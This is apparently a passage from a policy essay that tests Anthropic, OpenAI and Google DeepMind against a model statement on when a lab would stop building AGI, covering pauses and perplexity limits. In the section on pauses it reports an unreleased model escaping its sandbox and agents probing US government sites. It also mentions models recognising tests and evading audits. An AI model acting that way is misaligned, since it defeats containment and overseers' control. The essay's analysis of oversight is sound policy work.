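1. *It is trying to build AGI.* Yes, in substance. Anthropic prefers the phrase "powerful AI", but it is scaling systems to levels not known to be safe, which Barnett's footnote counts.
2. *AGI could cause human extinction.* Mostly. Its leaders have signed a statement about extinction, while the company's own essays tend to speak of catastrophe and loss of control.
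3. *A specific situation compels it.* Partly. Anthropic cites less careful developers and authoritarian states, but gives no rule for deciding which rivals count.
4. *It wishes it did not have to.* Partly. It would like a wiser world and a slower pace, yet Amodei also says he came into AI hoping to cure diseases.
5. *Its work makes extinction less likely.* Nearly. Amodei says that Anthropic lowers the overall risk from AI, without singling out extinction or giving figures.
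6. *Outside that situation, it would stop.* No.
7. *Named observations would make it consider stopping.* No.

Amodei makes one statement about stopping. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He wrote of this last belief that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

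That is a stronger verb than Barnett's "strongly consider", but the trigger is a change in Anthropic's beliefs, which outsiders cannot check, and it does not depend on what rivals do. If the United States and China signed a treaty and inspectors confirmed that both were keeping it, Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would be a much weaker reason to build AI. His other two reasons would remain, and by his own account he would want to keep building, though more slowly. He could not honestly sign part 6, but he could still fill in part 7 by naming the test results, or the kind of incident, that would persuade him that nobody can build AI safely.

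## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said since

In its 2018 charter, published five years before Barnett's post, OpenAI committed to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". It made this commitment because it feared that the late stages of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions.

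### A promise to stop and assist

The trigger is a fact about the outside world, as Barnett wanted, and OpenAI promises to stop, whereas a lab in Barnett's draft would only "strongly consider" stopping. But outsiders can't check whether the trigger has occurred, because OpenAI decides which projects are value-aligned and nobody can measure a company's chance of building AGI within two years. The charter also has no procedure for deciding whether a company such as Anthropic qualifies. OpenAI could fix much of this by naming the projects it would help and the outside forecasters whose estimates it would accept.

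OpenAI also commits in the charter to staying at the cutting edge of AI, because it thinks policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. This fits awkwardly with its commitment to stop competing and help another project, which applies only if that project is about to build AGI first. The further ahead OpenAI is, the less likely it is to have to stop.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out how OpenAI now operates and left out its charter's promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer do so. That is probably too strong, given the terms of OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, when its main business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. According to Delaware News (2025), Delaware's attorney general agreed not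 to object to the restructuring on condition that the new company use the charter's principles to carry out that mission.

Not For Private Gain, a group that criticized the original restructuring plan, welcomes this as a renewed commitment in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The group adds that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it isn't.

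When OpenAI restructured, it agreed in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) that its directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on safety and security issues. A committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company can also block a model's release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. However, Not For Private Gain found that the nonprofit's and the company's boards have almost the same members, and that the nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's value grows tenfold within 15 years, which gives it a reason to favour speed. The committee's power also applies to releases, whereas Barnett asked when a lab would stop building.

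### Why OpenAI builds

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the company's reasons for building AGI in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which a commenter cited in reply to Barnett. He expected AGI to bring abundance, faster economic growth and new scientific knowledge, along with serious risks of misuse, accidents and disruption. He thought the benefits would be so great that permanently stopping its development was neither possible nor desirable.

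That answers a demand few critics make. Altman had shown a draft to Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, and even Soares agreed with the sentence. A halt of ten or twenty years is a different demand, and the essay contains an argument against waiting. Many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly to avoid a compute overhang, meaning a large stock of chips that a sudden advance in AI could use all at once. This argument is weaker now. In *Our principles*, Altman describes OpenAI "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small", which adds to the stock of chips that an early arrival was meant to keep small.

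Soares published his comments on the draft. He praised the charter's promise and wrote "hooray" beside the statement that OpenAI would operate as if the risks were existential, but he disagreed with most of the strategy. Altman hoped releasing a series of weaker systems would give humanity more than one chance to get AGI right. Soares doubted this approach would help with the problems he foresaw, and thought it looked like a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work.

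Altman also wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Soares replied that if capabilities stopped advancing that day, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to do. Amodei now says that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. If Soares was right, Barnett's fourth reason for building AGI, that researchers need larger models, was already a poor one in 2023.

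One of Altman's edits bears directly on Barnett's request. The draft said that if the downsides of releasing models came to outweigh the upsides, OpenAI "would significantly change our plans". Soares, whose overall judgement was that OpenAI was on track to get everyone killed, found this too vague and asked Altman to spell it out. The published version adds only the words "around continuous deployment", so it covers how OpenAI releases models but not whether OpenAI would stop building them.

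In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever repeated the argument from benefits in *Governance of superintelligence* and added that trying to prevent superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because it gets cheaper to build every year and more and more developers are working on it. They wrote that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Three months earlier, Altman had said it was lucky that AGI would need so much computing power that the world would know who was working on it. The two statements are compatible if costs fall far enough, but the earlier one implies that for a time governments could monitor a halt without watching everybody. The essay also suggested that developers could collectively agree to limit how fast frontier AI improves each year. A reader asked why OpenAI didn't offer to arrange this with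 other labs in the meantime.

OpenAI sounds even more enthusiastic in its 2026 documents. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America and say that OpenAI wants to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They also believe that the future is safer when many people and companies hold power. This view is nearly the opposite of the fear of "multi-polar scenarios" that Barnett offered as a possible excuse, so OpenAI can't easily say that competition forces it to build AGI.

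The same plan relies on the hope that Barnett criticised. One of OpenAI's three main goals is to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki think that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside staff. They say the company will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. They also want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary.

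### Two pauses and a proposal

In 2026 OpenAI stopped training while its rivals continued, a step that Barnett's draft did not ask for. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in late September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that this was the second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future.

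These pauses are better evidence than any essay could be that a leading lab can stop for a while and survive. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, and it made its own confidence the condition for resuming. In April, Altman had written that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He didn't say what would start such a period.

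Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports the two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Labs would agree on limits that could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather give up superintelligence altogether than let people lose control of their own future.

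That sentence is the closest OpenAI has come to saying that it might give up its goal. It is seriously flawed as a guide to action, because people may not notice that they have lost control until it is too late to stop. It needs an earlier warning sign, the details of which the proposal leaves open. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that borrows the essay's title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a bit harsh, because OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure them eight days earlier.

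### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that labs compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss.

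Suppose a model gave the two tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The values of −ln p are 0.69 and 2.08, so the loss is their average, 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. A model that chose among four equally likely options for each token would have the same perplexity. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI measures this on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. Perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1 over that range. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a loss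 of about 0.68 to 0.70, where perplexity is roughly 2. Pachocki doesn't know what those abilities will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit for misalignment and better at recognising tests.

He therefore wants labs to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The Rupture Brief also quotes him telling an interviewer, "We must establish a stopping point."

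A limit on perplexity has some advantages over the more familiar limit on computing power. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so a fixed limit on computation allows better models every year. A limit on perplexity would account for those gains. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers perplexity a good candidate for such a measure and thanks OpenAI for publishing figures that help its competitors.

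Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's figures and an offer to collaborate. But Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He says that it misses much of what makes models capable and that labs can game it. Because loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, he also argues that limiting it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model earns rewards for good answers.

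Citing Kaplan's figures, The Rupture Brief reports that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from training after the stage that perplexity measures. Kaplan warns that pushing labs to rely more on that later training may be more dangerous.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this loophole using models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading labs, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because labs that hit the limit would put more effort into everything it doesn't cover.

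Loss per token is also hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If OpenAI's model reads a passage as 100 tokens with a loss of 0.99 each, its total loss is 99. A rival's model that predicts the passage equally well but reads it as 130 tokens has a loss of 99/130, or 0.76, per token. The rival would seem to have made all the progress since GPT-3.5, even though its model predicts the text no better than OpenAI's.

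Labs could solve this by dividing by the number of characters instead and testing on the same text. But labs could train on the text unless it stayed secret, so someone outside the labs should hold it and run the test. The Rupture Brief says neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan suggests evaluators inside the labs.

Even with these changes, the limit would not quite be a stopping condition in Barnett's sense. Like an RSP, it would depend on a lab's own model, so a treaty or a rival's withdrawal would not trigger it. OpenAI has also not committed to stopping at any figure if other labs refuse to join. But a common limit would address the fear of being overtaken, and Pachocki includes a condition for resuming, which Barnett left out. OpenAI could write a first version now: "We will not train a model with a loss below 0.70, on a text that an independent evaluator holds,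 until we have a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring." It would also have to say which rivals must make the same promise.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has published much more about how to make AGI safe than about why it should build AGI. In its April 2025 post *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the company said AGI would help with drug discovery, economic growth and climate change. Like OpenAI's main reasons, these are benefits of AGI, and they would still apply if every rival stopped building it.

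The post introduced a long technical paper by Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They give existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity" as clear examples of severe harm, which is franker than most company documents. They sort the dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where no single one could have prevented the harm by acting differently. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves structural risks aside. That is reasonable for a technical paper, but the risk Barnett asked about, a race between labs, is structural. To address misalignment, they plan partly to have AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, as OpenAI also hopes to do.

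Google DeepMind first published its Frontier Safety Framework, its equivalent of an RSP, in 2024. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards, and describes how the company will test for them and respond. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation and extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. Like other RSPs, the framework gives no condition under which the company would no longer want to build AGI.

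Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's co-founder, has been much more forthcoming than the company. He signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too, and he said he thought so. He has long hoped that scientists would take the last steps to AGI together, in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva.

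Hassabis's answer at Davos comes closer to part 6 of Barnett's statement than any official document from the three labs does. But it was one person's reply to a hypothetical question, and Hassabis does not control Google, which owns the lab and sells its models. If Google put the same answer on its website, policymakers could hold the company to it.

### What employees say

Employees asked for a slowdown before most of their leaders did. Constantin counts 1,134 AI company staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signing did not commit their employers to slow down alone. By the end of September, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all called for a slower pace or agreed that one was needed, so staff and leaders differed little on this point.

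The letter does not say what staff think of part 5, the claim that their own lab makes extinction less likely. Staff know more about their lab's systems than outsiders do, so their opinion would be useful evidence. Each lab could survey its staff anonymously about the claim and publish the results.

### Part by part

The verdicts below are based on company documents and statements leaders made on their company's behalf. The table includes a note where a leader's personal remarks go further.

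| Part of the model statement | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It is trying to build AGI | Yes. AGI is in its mission. | Yes. |
| 2. AGI could cause human extinction | Mostly. It called the risks existential in 2023, but now writes more about losing control. | Yes, in its 2025 technical paper. |
| 3. A specific situation compels it to build | Partly. It says stopping AI would be risky and difficult, but relies mainly on benefits. | No. It cites benefits. |
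| 4. It wishes it did not have to | No. It calls building smarter AI imperative. | No, though Hassabis would prefer a slower, shared effort. |
| 5. Its work makes extinction less likely | Only by implication. It says it must be at the cutting edge to have influence. | No. It describes safeguards without comparing the risk if it dropped out. |
| 6. Outside that situation, it would stop | No, except to assist a safer project that is close to AGI. | No, though Hassabis said he thought he would support a universal pause. |
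| 7. Named observations would make it consider stopping | Partly. The charter has a trigger that outsiders can't check, and the proposed limit has no agreed figure. | No. Its framework covers only its own models. |
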